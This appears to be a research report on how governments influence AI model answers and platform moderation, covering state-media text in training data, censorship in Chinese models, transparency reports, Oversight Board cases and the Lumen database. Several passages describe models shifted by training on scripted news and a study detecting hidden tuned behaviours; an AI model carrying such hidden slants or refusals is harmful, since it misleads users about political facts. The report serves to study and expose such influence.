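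About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

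The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the general Chinese web. A model is unlikely to guess ten words correctly by chance, so this is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but it does not show that they changed the opinions the models express.

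For that, the researchers needed to alter a model's training themselves. They took Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

- news that the state had scripted;
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from similar dates;
- general Chinese web text that matched neither source.

They then asked each version about Chinese politics. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable than the original's almost 80% of the time. The original had called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the model denied this and called it a democracy. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less.

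This is the only one of the six studies that changes the suspected cause and observes the effect. It shows that scripted news can shift a model and does so more than other Chinese text. But the articles were added at the end of the model's pretraining, when new material tends to have more influence, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely this resembles commercial training. Llama 3.1 showed a similar effect.

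The fourth study looked for the same slant in commercial models. If Chinese state media had influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more on text in the language of the question. The researchers translated pairs of GPT-3.5 answers into the same language, so that the nine research assistants comparing them would not know which had originally been in Chinese. The assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

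The researchers extended the comparison by using other models as judges. The Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Frank found that AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as human raters, which is a reason to be wary of such scores. Waight and colleagues, however, checked their judges against human labels and found that correcting for errors barely changed the results.

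A fifth study repeated the test with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern.

The last study compared 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not simply reflect a more positive tone in some languages.

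The main tests ran between November 2023 and February 2025, on models that are now old. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues used newer models to repeat the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the comparison between countries. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, less press freedom went with more pro-government answers, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models also completed state media phrases far more often than the older ones had.

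The studies make a strong case that text from controlled media affects commercial models, but they do not measure how much of the slant it causes. Some of the slant might also arise because developers tuned their models less carefully in Chinese, or because Chinese writers are more positive about China for reasons of their own. Censorship complicates the last explanation, because a government that removes criticism from the web also changes which independent writing remains there.

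*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence a model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to the Associated Press about their study.

### Models made in China

Because China publishes its rules, researchers know what kind of influence to look for in Chinese models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tried to separate the effects of imposed restrictions from those of inherited training data. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

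Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models had only absorbed the habits and gaps of censored Chinese text, they should have refused mainly when the questions were in Chinese. Pan and Xu also picked out 30 less sensitive topics, which the Chinese government allows people to discuss. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on these topics. If weaker technology or different customers explained the refusals, the Chinese models should have refused these questions just as often as the others.

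The timing of a model's release is another clue. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested was based on one released before China's 2023 rules took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But it also came out of academic research, which could explain why it refused less.

These comparisons make deliberate restriction the most likely main cause. Training text alone does not easily explain why a model also refuses in English, or why it answers a less sensitive question about the same country. Pan and Xu still describe their evidence as observational, because they compared finished models and could not change the rules to see what happened. Seven of their nine models also date from 2023.

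Counting refusals also misses false or slanted answers. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Frank found that answers from one Chinese model family moved closer to the Communist Party's account of events over three generations, while refusals fell from 25% to zero. Someone counting only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended. Frank used a single AI judge to score the answers, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

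### Telling the causes apart

Any of several causes could lead a model to refuse to write a flyer against Thailand's king. A Thai official may have asked the developer to make it refuse. The developer may have decided on its own to avoid trouble in Thailand. It may have trained the model not to help with anything that could get people arrested, without thinking of Thailand. Or the model may have learned from its training text that people seldom criticise the king.

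An apparent refusal can also reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, counted some answers as refusals because the model said it did not know the person.

Developers' own values can also affect a model's answers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. The models' judgements differed between regions such as China, Russia and the West, but also among American models. A difference between a Chinese model and an American one is therefore not enough to show that a government caused it.

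The causes can also combine. A lèse-majesté law may make a developer cautious without any official contacting it. To separate the causes, testers need comparisons for which different causes predict different results:

| Evidence | What it helps to separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its tuned version | Text learned in pretraining from later tuning | Why the developer tuned the model that way |
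| The same model on different services | Restrictions in the weights from a provider's filters | Whether a host has altered the model |
| Matching requests about different countries | A general safety rule from special treatment of one government | Whether real dangers differ between the countries |
| The same request in several languages | Inherited text from a rule that applies in every language | Whether the developer tuned each language differently |
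| The same requests before and after a dated government request | A new restriction from an old habit | What else changed in the same update |
| The developer's letters, guidelines and training examples | A government's request from the company's own decision | Conversations that nobody wrote down |

#### Base models and tuned versions

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the internal activity of a pretrained model from Alibaba's Qwen family (the base model) with that of its fine-tuned version. The researchers trained the base model to imitate the tuned one on harmless text, but the two models' activity still differed sharply on topics sensitive to China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such difference. This suggests that the difference came from Alibaba's tuning, but the researchers do not conclude that anyone installed the behaviour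 deliberately, since tuning can have side effects.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compares Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with a version that DeepSeek had tuned for reasoning. Only the DeepSeek version showed patterns "consistent with censorship tuning". This comparison, too, shows where the change was introduced but not why. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers inherit its restrictions. A developer who uses those answers to copy R1's reasoning skill could therefore copy its censorship unintentionally.

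A base model may also reflect government influence. China's standard calls for developers to filter data before pretraining, and comparing the base model with the tuned version would not reveal what that filtering removed.

#### Different services

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often 19 models comply with requests for ordinary political claims and for claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the ordinary requests and 18% of the China-critical ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied 64 percentage points less often with the China-critical requests, but Moonshot's servers rejected 55 of those 200 prompts with an error code that identified a content filter. Those 55 rejections therefore reflect deployment-time influence or company policy. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with China-critical requests (83%) than with ordinary ones (70%), which suggests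 general political caution rather than protection of China.

The results of such comparisons sometimes conflict. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, but that the version on Amazon's cloud service did not. That finding alone would suggest that the restriction lies outside the weights. Yet when the Oversight Board used DeepSeek-R1 through Google's cloud with the extra filters off, 84% of the opinions the model gave on China's authorities were still favourable.

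Both observations could be correct. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes restrictions in both DeepSeek-R1's weights and its official app, where filters can interrupt or overwrite an answer. The tests also used different questions, and hosts may run different versions or add their own instructions. To locate a restriction, a tester has to download the weights and run them without added filters or instructions, which is impossible for closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

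#### Before and after a request

Testers have the best chance of connecting a change in a model to a government when they know the date of the government's request. For example, in May a model might refuse 10% of requests for flyers against a certain president. His government complains in June, and by July the model refuses 40%. Over the same period, the refusal rate for flyers against other presidents rises from 10% to 15%. This suggests that about 5 points of the 30-point increase came from a general change in the model, and the other 25 are specific to the president whose government complained.

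The estimate would be stronger if a rival developer that had received no complaint showed no similar jump. It could still be wrong if the developer that received the complaint had already planned the change, as Google had planned its limits on election questions before India's advisory.

The method needs answers saved before the request, because testers cannot question a model after its developer has withdrawn it. Testers could collect these answers by putting a fixed set of questions to every new version on a regular schedule. They would have to score the content of answers as well as refusals, or they would miss a shift like the one Frank found.

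Testers also need the date of the request, but if an official made it in a private call, only the official and the developer know that date. The Oversight Board therefore recommends that developers disclose government requests that affect their models' output. With a dated record, testers could check whether the model's answers changed after the request in the way the official had asked. The record alone would not prove that the request had worked, since the developer could have ignored it.

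## What have platforms' transparency reports revealed and missed?

Testers of AI models lack a dated record of government influence, and platforms' transparency reports are the closest thing to one. The reports show which governments ask for removals, and some also show how often the company agrees. But each company decides what to count, and its report may leave out requests that officials make informally or by reporting content as a violation of the company's own rules.

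### How a request becomes a number

Requests reach Google as court orders, letters from national and local agencies, and messages from police, according to Google's *Government requests to remove content*. Users forward some of them too, for example by attaching a court order that declares certain content illegal. As Google's *Transparency Report* notes, many of these court orders are not directed at Google, but the company counts them anyway. It sorts the senders into ten categories, such as data protection authorities, under the scheme in Google's *What is a content removal request?*

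A single government request can ask for the removal of thousands of items, such as web addresses, videos or accounts. Google records both requests and items, along with the product and the reason, such as defamation or national security. In *Transparency Data*, Kieran Maynard, who was a primary author of the Greater China portion of Google's report from 2014 to 2024, counts 22 reasons, 42 products and 160 countries in Google's figures for 2019 to mid-2025.

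Google then records whether it removed the content for legal reasons, removed it under its own policies, found that it was already gone, could not find it, lacked enough information, or took no action. Maynard calculates the removal rate by adding up the first three outcomes. Suppose a government names 100 items. Google removes 20 because they are illegal and 40 because they break its policies, finds that 15 are already gone, and leaves 25 alone. The removal rate is 75%, but Google removed only 20 items for legal reasons.

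A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect carelessly written requests rather than Google's resistance to government pressure. Google points out that some requests are too vague to act on, for instance because they give no web address.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, counts differently. Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* explains that staff first compare the reported content with the Community Standards, the company's worldwide rules, and remove it everywhere if it breaks them. If it doesn't, lawyers check whether the request is valid and the content illegal, and other staff assess the effect on human rights. Meta may then withhold the content in the country concerned. Meta's report on local law includes only content withheld in this way.

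Meta's *Case studies* include a Saudi request from August 2026 that shows how much this rule leaves out. The Saudi communications regulator asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles, including some that carried political satire or belonged to media and activist organisations. Meta removed 92 for breaking the Community Standards and withheld the other 91 in Saudi Arabia. Saudi users lost access to all 183, but only the 91 that Meta withheld belong in the local-law count. The 92 it removed belong in a separate report on the Community Standards, mixed in with everything that ordinary users and Meta's software flagged.

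### One row, read closely

Indonesia is by far the largest entry in Meta's newest figures, with over 27 million items withheld between July and December 2025, according to Meta's *Indonesia*. The vast majority concerned gambling, and Indonesian law required Meta to find and block them itself. Reports from the communications ministry led to only about 24,000 restrictions, fewer than one in a thousand.

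Meta's worldwide total for the same half-year was also just over 27 million, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so almost all of it came from this one row. The total had been over 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 and about 35 million in the first half of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that fall to less automated blocking in Indonesia. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that governments around the world had become less restrictive.

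Meta counts a post once for every country where it withholds it, and its count includes content reported by private individuals as well as by officials. It publishes how much it withheld but not how much it was asked to withhold, so readers cannot calculate a compliance rate. In another August 2026 case, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded restrictions on 100 pages and profiles linked to activists and political organisations abroad. Meta temporarily withheld 23 and took no action on 77. The standard count excludes those 77, and the public knows about them only because Meta chose to write up the case.

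Google's figures allow readers to compare requests with items. The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025) reported that those 279 requests covered 1,023 items, which is between three and four items per request. By early 2025, Google's totals since 2011 were 489,007 requests and 5,605,014 items, an average of about eleven items per request.

### How the practice spread

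In April 2010, Google released its first figures, which covered the second half of 2009. Britain had made 59 removal requests, the sixth-highest number, and Google had agreed to three-quarters of them, according to ITPro's *Google reveals UK's censorship and snooping demands*. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, presented the figures as a step beyond the messages Google already showed users when it removed search results.

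*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces how the practice spread. Google's reporting in 2010 showed more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions, including 398 from Brazil that named over 19,000 items. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon began publishing reports too, but only six companies were doing so in 2012. After Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, disclosed in 2013 how the National Security Agency collected people's communications, companies had a strong reason to show what they gave governments and what they refused. More than 60 companies were publishing reports by 2015, and 88 by 2021.

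In 2015, Etsy, an online marketplace, added a new kind of report on how it enforced its own rules, and other platforms adopted the idea. Many now publish separate figures on legal demands and rule enforcement, so a removal prompted by a government can be counted as an ordinary rule violation.

New voluntary reporting by major platforms has declined steeply since 2021. Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X, had stopped updating its global transparency pages by early 2024, though it still filed the report that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. X has since resumed global reporting, and the Oversight Board links to a 2025 edition with a section on government legal requests. During the break, outsiders could not use X's global figures to see whether its handling of government demands had changed under Musk.

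### What publication has changed

Journalists have used the reports to question governments. The Daily Star compared Bangladesh's 279 requests with the 337 Google received in the same months of 2024, when the Awami League was in power. The new government responded that it had not asked for the removal of news, commentary or posts unless they involved misinformation or propaganda. That reply is open to dispute, since a government can call almost any criticism propaganda, but officials did have to explain themselves in public.

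The reports have also exposed weaknesses inside companies. Bommasani and colleagues found in X's first report under the Digital Services Act that Polish, Hebrew, Dutch and several other languages were each the primary language of at most two moderators, compared with more than 2,000 for English. Regulators required X to disclose these figures, and a company choosing its own statistics might well have left them out.

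Campaigners have had some success improving the reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation ranked companies on how they handled users' privacy and speech, and high-scoring firms such as Apple and WordPress publicised their scores. Twitter reorganised its reports to follow a toolkit from New America and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

There is much less evidence that governments now make fewer requests. The request volumes in Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* were the highest in more than a decade of reporting. Use of Google's services had also grown, and nobody knows how many requests officials would have made if Google had kept them secret. Bangladesh's requests fell by 17%, but the change of government is at least as likely to be the reason as Google's report.

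Bommasani and colleagues argue that publication can deter censorship by creating public pressure, but they also note that platforms have an incentive to comply with even unethical requests to keep access to a market. Both pressures probably exist, but disclosure could not deter requests that are never reported.

### Informal requests

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups, an Egyptian user shared an Al Jazeera news post on Facebook, adding only the word "Ooh". The news post quoted a threat by the military wing of Hamas. Facebook removed the user's post under its rules on dangerous organisations, then restored it when the Oversight Board took up the case.

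The Oversight Board had heard allegations that Facebook was removing Palestinian content to satisfy Israel. In *Shared Al Jazeera post*, it asked Facebook whether Israel had made official or unofficial requests about content related to the conflict, how many it had made, and how many Facebook had followed. Facebook answered that it had received no "valid legal request" about this user's post. It declined to answer the rest and gave no specific reason.

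The reply was so narrow that it could be accurate even if an Israeli official had emailed Facebook about a hundred similar posts. In demands published by Access Now, a coalition called on Facebook to disclose the legal and voluntary requests it received from the Israeli government and its Cyber Unit. The Board never established whether such requests had affected what Facebook removed. Facebook's report could not have settled this, because it covered only content the company had withheld under local law.

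### Officials who use the company's own rules

A London police request left a better record, partly because the Oversight Board obtained documents from the police. In January 2022 the Metropolitan Police emailed Meta to ask it to review all content containing "Secrets Not Safe", a track by the rapper Chinx (OS). The track was drill, a kind of rap in which performers often boast of violence, and the police feared it could provoke retaliation between gangs. They did not allege that the track broke any law.

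Meta decided that the lyrics contained a veiled threat and removed a 21-second clip from an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers. The account's owner appealed and a moderator restored the clip, although Meta's system should not have allowed an appeal for this type of decision. After a second police request eight days later, Meta removed the clip again. Meta notified the owner each time but did not mention the police.

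One email led to 164 removals beyond the original clip. According to the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022), Meta's staff removed 52 other posts featuring the track, including one by Chinx (OS) himself, whose account Meta later deleted. Meta's software removed matching content another 112 times. Meta's report on government requests included none of these removals, because Meta had acted under its Community Standards.

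The Board ruled that Meta had lacked enough evidence of a credible threat. It also asked how many police requests ended in removals under Meta's own rules. Meta declined to say, so the Board used Britain's freedom of information law to ask the police. The police first reported making 286 requests to social media and streaming companies in a year, all about drill music. In January 2023 they corrected the figure to 992, of which 879 had led to removals. Only 28 of the requests concerned Meta's platforms, and 24 of those led to removals.

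The correction more than tripled the count, so a government's own records are not a reliable substitute for a company's. But without the government's records, no outsider would have known that every music request had targeted a genre associated with young Black Londoners. The Board wanted Meta to have the data to notice such a pattern, though it took no position on whether the targeting was sound police work.

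### The Board's recommendations and Meta's response

The Oversight Board had already raised the problem in July 2021, in a case about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party who is imprisoned in Turkey. Facebook had removed a post inviting people to discuss his solitary confinement, after losing an internal instruction that allowed such posts. The Board had no reason to think a government was involved, but it was concerned that neither it nor the user would have been told if one had been.

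The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook tell users whether a government request had led to a removal, and publish the number and outcome of government requests made under the Community Standards. In the Al Jazeera case, it asked for separate figures on requests that led to removal under Facebook's rules, restriction under local law, or no action. After the drill case, it also recommended a standard form requiring officials to name the rule they believed a post had broken and give evidence. It also asked for figures by country and agency, and for regular checks for bias.

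Meta agreed to much of this. In August 2021 it promised to work on both the notices and the figures. That October, in *Oversight Board Selects a case related to an Al Jazeera post* (2021), it committed to reporting every request from someone it could clearly identify as acting for a government.

Meta's reply to the drill recommendations was more cautious. *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence* explains that requests arrive by many routes, from physical mail to online forms, and that a police officer can press the same report button as any other user. Meta had begun introducing a special contact form for some officials and planned to re-examine a random sample of government requests. It gave no date for publishing the figures.

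In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta marked the reporting recommendation as partly implemented and complete, and said it would give no further updates. It cited its case studies and its reports for the European Union and Turkey. The EU report covers member states' requests under local law and the Community Standards, and the Turkish report counts official requests and their outcomes. Neither report covers Britain, so if the Metropolitan Police sent the same email today, the removals would still be missing from Meta's published counts unless Meta wrote up the case.

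Meta gives no worldwide figure for the government requests it can recognise. It is right that it cannot recognise an official who uses the ordinary report button, but that does not explain the omission. The London police, for example, used email and got the attention of a specialist team. Meta also split the Saudi request into 92 removals and 91 restrictions, and it produces fuller figures for the EU and Turkey. The remaining obstacles seem to be cost and priorities as much as technology.

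Meta has made more progress on notifying users. The Oversight Board says Meta carried out the Board's guidance on notices in 2024. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) reports that in the first quarter of 2025 the company withheld over 18 million pieces of content on Facebook and over 500,000 on Instagram under local law, and notified the user in nearly every case.

In one year, the share of eligible content removed under the Community Standards for which users were successfully notified rose from 81% to 90% on Facebook and from 79% to 95% on Instagram. But Meta did not separate removals prompted by governments from those prompted by other users, so the figures cannot show whether someone in the position of the drill account's owner would now learn that the police were involved.

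### Automatic blocking and direct portals

Both the Saudi and the London cases began with a request that somebody could log. Indonesia's gambling rules instead require Meta to search for the material and block it without waiting for the ministry. Meta says such obligations are uncommon and that it tries to limit them by testing its software for accuracy and reviewing whether the blocks are still necessary. Including the blocked items in its report is better than leaving them out, but they are so numerous that they obscure the restrictions officials individually requested.

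India has made individual requests easier to send. Its home ministry runs Sahyog, a portal through which officials send removal notices directly to platforms. X challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court and lost in September 2025. A company can count the notices it receives through Sahyog, but because many agencies use the portal, readers can learn little from a national total about which agency requested what.

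Affected users in India may not find out either. In most countries, when Meta notifies a user of a restriction, it usually names the authority behind it. It does not in India, Brazil, Hong Kong, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia or Costa Rica, mainly because of legal obligations and regulatory considerations.

### Figures that cannot be compared

Automattic, which owns Tumblr, shows that a company can separately report the government requests it handles under its own rules. In the first half of 2025, it received 171 government demands to remove content. It removed content for breaking its policies in 85% of these cases, and solely because of the demand in only 4%. If Automattic had counted as Meta does, it would have reported only about seven of the 171 demands.

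| Company | What it counts | Government requests handled under its own rules | Requests it did not act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Requests and the items they name | Included | Shown as an outcome |
| Meta | Items withheld in each country | Left out of the worldwide count | Visible only in selected cases |
| Automattic | Requests and the sites they name | Shown as a separate percentage | Readers can work out the share |

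Even within one company's report, the choice of unit can change how countries rank. Russia sent Automattic 97 requests naming 79 sites, while South Korea sent 24 requests naming 3,510. Russia looks like the more active censor by number of requests, and South Korea by number of sites. The figures do not show how many of those sites carried political speech and how many carried other material, such as sexual images posted without consent.

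Companies also change how they count removals and leave some out. Until early 2012, Google counted every advertisement it removed. It now counts the advertisements or web addresses named in a request, and one address can cover thousands of advertisements. A change in Google's figures across that date may therefore reflect the new method. Meta leaves out advertisements and Marketplace listings that it removes because of local law, since it removes them worldwide.

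Bommasani and colleagues trace these problems to companies' freedom to choose whether and what to report. A platform can report on matters that make it look good, and outsiders rarely have enough access to check the figures. The same freedom let X stop reporting and lets Meta decide which requests to publish in full, as case studies or through the Lumen database. Meta prioritizes requests of greatest public interest and withholds details that would endanger people or that it cannot legally reveal.

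### What the same form would miss in an AI model

A third case from August 2026 resembles a demand on an AI model more closely than any other case Meta has published. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to adjust Threads' algorithms so that fewer people would see content about a 2025 traffic incident. The ministry could have restricted access to Threads if Meta refused. Meta removed certain topics from the "Trending Now" list in Vietnam, but users could still search for the posts and see them in their feeds. A count of withheld items would not include this change because Meta withheld no posts, even though the change affected what people were likely to read.

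Most requests to change a model's training would have this form. For example, an official might ask for more caution about a king, and the developer might add a few hundred training examples. Under Google's method, this would count as one request and perhaps one item. The developer would have no way to count the less cautious answers its model would otherwise have given, whereas Meta could count 164 further removals after the drill email because the posts existed.

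The outcome categories would also fit badly. A retrained model might still write about the king, only more mildly, so neither "removed" nor "no action taken" would describe what the developer had done. A table by country would not show who was affected either, because it would list only the country that made the request, while a change to the weights reaches users everywhere.

Requests that companies handle under their own rules would probably be the largest gap. When a government complains, a developer can almost always find support for the requested change in its own guidelines on harassment, accuracy or safety. If it followed Meta's order of review, it would check the complaint against those guidelines first, agree, retrain the model and report nothing. The developer might believe it had decided independently, as Meta did about the drill track.

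Standing rules would be harder to see in AI outputs than on platforms. Meta blocks millions of items under Indonesia's gambling law and can count them. China's training standard, by contrast, takes effect before a model answers anything. A developer could report how many documents its filters discarded, but readers could not tell from that figure which answers had changed.

Platforms also have an outside check that developers would lack. The owner of the drill account appealed within hours, and the case eventually led the Board to the police records. If a developer left a request out of its report, there might be nobody able to object.

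## What has the Lumen database added by publishing the requests themselves?

Besides reporting how many removal requests they receive, some platforms send copies of them to Lumen, a public database where anyone can look up who asked for what. Wendy Seltzer founded it in 2002 as Chilling Effects, when she was a fellow at what is now Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Lumen's *About Us* describes it as an independent research project of the centre.

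Seltzer began with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that shields a website from liability for its users' copyright violations if it removes the material when a rights holder complains. The website therefore has little reason to question a complaint. Few complaints reach a court, and outsiders could not see how people were using the law. By 2015 the project also covered defamation, privacy and court orders. According to Harvard Law School's *Shine On*, it took the name Lumen because its old name implied that the requests were suppressing legitimate speech.

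Lumen held about 18 million notices at the end of 2021. By mid-2025 it held about 43 million, which referred to almost 10 billion web addresses, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*. Google is the largest contributor, and most contributors send only copyright complaints. Government requests are unlikely to exceed a few per cent of the total. Even if Google had sent Lumen every government request it counted between 2011 and early 2025, those requests would make up only about 1% of the notices, though other companies have also sent some.

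### From a ministry's letter to a public page

Suppose a ministry asks Google to remove a blog post from its search results. Google generally sends Lumen the ministry's name, the post's address, the country, the date, the ministry's explanation and any non-confidential attachments. It leaves out contact details. Google sends the copy whether or not it removes the post, so the entry doesn't show whether Google agreed. When Google cannot share a request, it sometimes points readers to a placeholder page on Lumen, so they can at least see that a request exists.

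Meta shares only some of the orders it receives from governments and courts, but adds a summary of what it did in response. It first removes information about users and the people who reported the content.

Lumen's software then looks for and deletes email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. Publishing a notice can still repeat the harm it was meant to stop, since someone who wants a false accusation removed may have to quote it. Google therefore withholds the names of most people who complain of defamation. Lumen tries to cut the allegedly defamatory wording and generally removes any it missed if the sender asks. It usually keeps the names of rights holders and the location of the disputed material, because it considers a notice meaningless without them.

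Keeping the location creates another problem, because a list of removed pages can lead readers straight to them. Copyright enforcers worried about this with links to pirated films and music. In February 2020, Lumen (2020) announced that visitors who were not logged in would see less of each notice. They now see which website a complaint concerns but not the exact page. According to Lumen's *Researchers*, a visitor can open one full notice every 24 hours by entering an email address to receive a single-use link. For websites likely to host intimate images published without consent, Lumen may show the full addresses only to approved researchers.

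Approved researchers can also search and download notices in bulk. At the public rate, someone with one email address would need 93 years to read 34,000 notices, so Lumen's decisions about access largely determine who can study patterns. It generally approves people and non-profit organisations that plan to publish journalism, academic work or policy research.

Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* describes how Lumen turned down an application from the newsletter's writer in February 2026. She wanted to examine one prolific sender of takedown notices and publish the results. Lumen replied that her plans did not fit its "current goals and mission", and did not explain further when she asked. This is one applicant's account, and Lumen may have had a good reason. But its terms let it refuse anyone for any reason and describe no public appeal.

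### Forged orders and backdated articles

Publishing the requests let researchers check whether they were genuine. Eugene Volokh examined about 700 court orders that people had submitted to Google over four years. According to Harvard Law School, he found nearly 200 highly suspect and confirmed 80 as forgeries. Some senders had used image-editing software to change the names on real orders, and one company's business was based on fake ones. Google's transparency report includes forwarded court orders, so its figures may include some of these forgeries as genuine orders.

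Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, found a different kind of fraud. Someone who wants a news article removed copies it to another website with an earlier date, files a copyright complaint alleging that the real article is the copy, and then deletes the fake. Tewari identified nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use this trick, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). The notices came from just 30 senders and targeted 550 domains, mostly news sites. The articles generally concerned alleged corruption or misconduct by the same set of people. A company's totals would have included these notices as copyright complaints without revealing the pattern.

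Evidence from Lumen has led to corrections. After The Wall Street Journal used the database to investigate backdated articles in 2020, Google restored 52,000 links. False complaints have continued, however. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) describes a complaint from DRF Corporation against an article in Press Gazette, a British trade publication. DRF falsely claimed that the article was copied from a Reddit post, which was on another subject. Google removed the article from its search results without notifying Press Gazette, then reinstated it a few days later. DRF had filed more than 10,000 such requests. Lumen can help a victim trace a complaint, but it publishes the notice after the company receives it and does not check who sent it.

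Governments can use copyright too. Waugh reports that Nicaraguan media received copyright complaints for publishing speeches by President Daniel Ortega. A platform that classifies requests by legal ground could easily count such a complaint as an ordinary copyright dispute. Someone reading the notice itself would at least see that the disputed material was a president's speech.

### Government orders against journalists and politicians

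Twitter reported withholding content in response to only 2% of India's requests in the second half of 2018. To find out whose content that was, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group, retrieved 53 Indian notices from Lumen, dated between August 2017 and August 2019. It then checked more than 400 accounts that the notices named or whose tweets they listed. CPJ's *India uses opaque legal process to suppress Kashmiri journalism, commentary on Twitter* (2019) reports that about 45% of the accounts mentioned Kashmir in their name, description or recent tweets. In India, Twitter was withholding 93 of the accounts, the vast majority from this Kashmir group.

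One account belonged to Kashmir Narrator, a magazine that had run a cover story on a militant who fought Indian rule. The government complained to Twitter about the account on 10 August 2018. By the end of the month, police had arrested the journalist who wrote the story, and Twitter had blocked more than 5,000 of the magazine's tweets in India. The 2% figure was consistent with Twitter resisting most demands, but readers could not tell from it that the accounts Twitter did withhold were concentrated on one disputed region.

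CPJ warned that the record was limited. By Twitter's own count, Indian requests specified 4,722 accounts between mid-2017 and the end of 2018, roughly ten times as many as CPJ found through Lumen over a longer period. Adam Holland, who manages Lumen, later said that Twitter seemed to have sent copies of everything it received, but that can hardly have been true of India. Twitter said it withheld requests that it was forbidden to share, which could explain much of the gap.

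CPJ's *How Turkey silences journalists online* (2018) used Turkish court orders in Lumen, a news organisation's list of blocked accounts and other sources to identify at least 59 journalists' and media accounts that Twitter was withholding in Turkey. The accounts had more than six million followers in total.

A single request can also be newsworthy. In 2021 Aroon Deep, a journalist at the Indian site Medianama, used Lumen to reveal that India had asked for the removal of hundreds of tweets critical of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's handling of Covid-19. On 21 January 2023 India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting ordered Twitter to block 50 tweets about a BBC documentary on Modi's role in the 2002 riots in Gujarat. Lumen's *What's Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From "Crowdstrike"?* notes in a round-up of cases that the tweets included some by journalists, news channels and several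 members of parliament. A transparency report would count this order as one request naming 50 items.

### When Twitter stopped sending copies

Twitter's system kept sending copies of requests to Lumen after Musk's takeover in October 2022, even after the company's regular transparency reports stopped. The news site Rest of World used the copies to work out how the new management handled government requests. Between 27 October 2022 and 27 April 2023, Twitter recorded 971 government and court requests. According to The Wire, it said it had complied fully with 808 and partly with 154, and gave no specific response for the other nine.

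Twitter complied fully with 83% of the 971 requests. Techdirt's *Twitter Abruptly Stops Reporting On Gov’t Requests* puts the rates for the second half of 2021 at about 51% for demands to remove content and about 40% for demands for user information. The 971 requests include both kinds, but the new rate is far above both earlier ones. A change in which countries made requests could account for part of the rise.

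Twitter stopped sending Lumen copies of the requests while Rest of World was working on the story. The company made its last submission on 15 April 2023 and told Lumen that its data-sharing policies were under review. Lumen still lists the company, now X, as not sending copies. X has resumed its transparency reports, but readers can no longer look up the requests counted in them.

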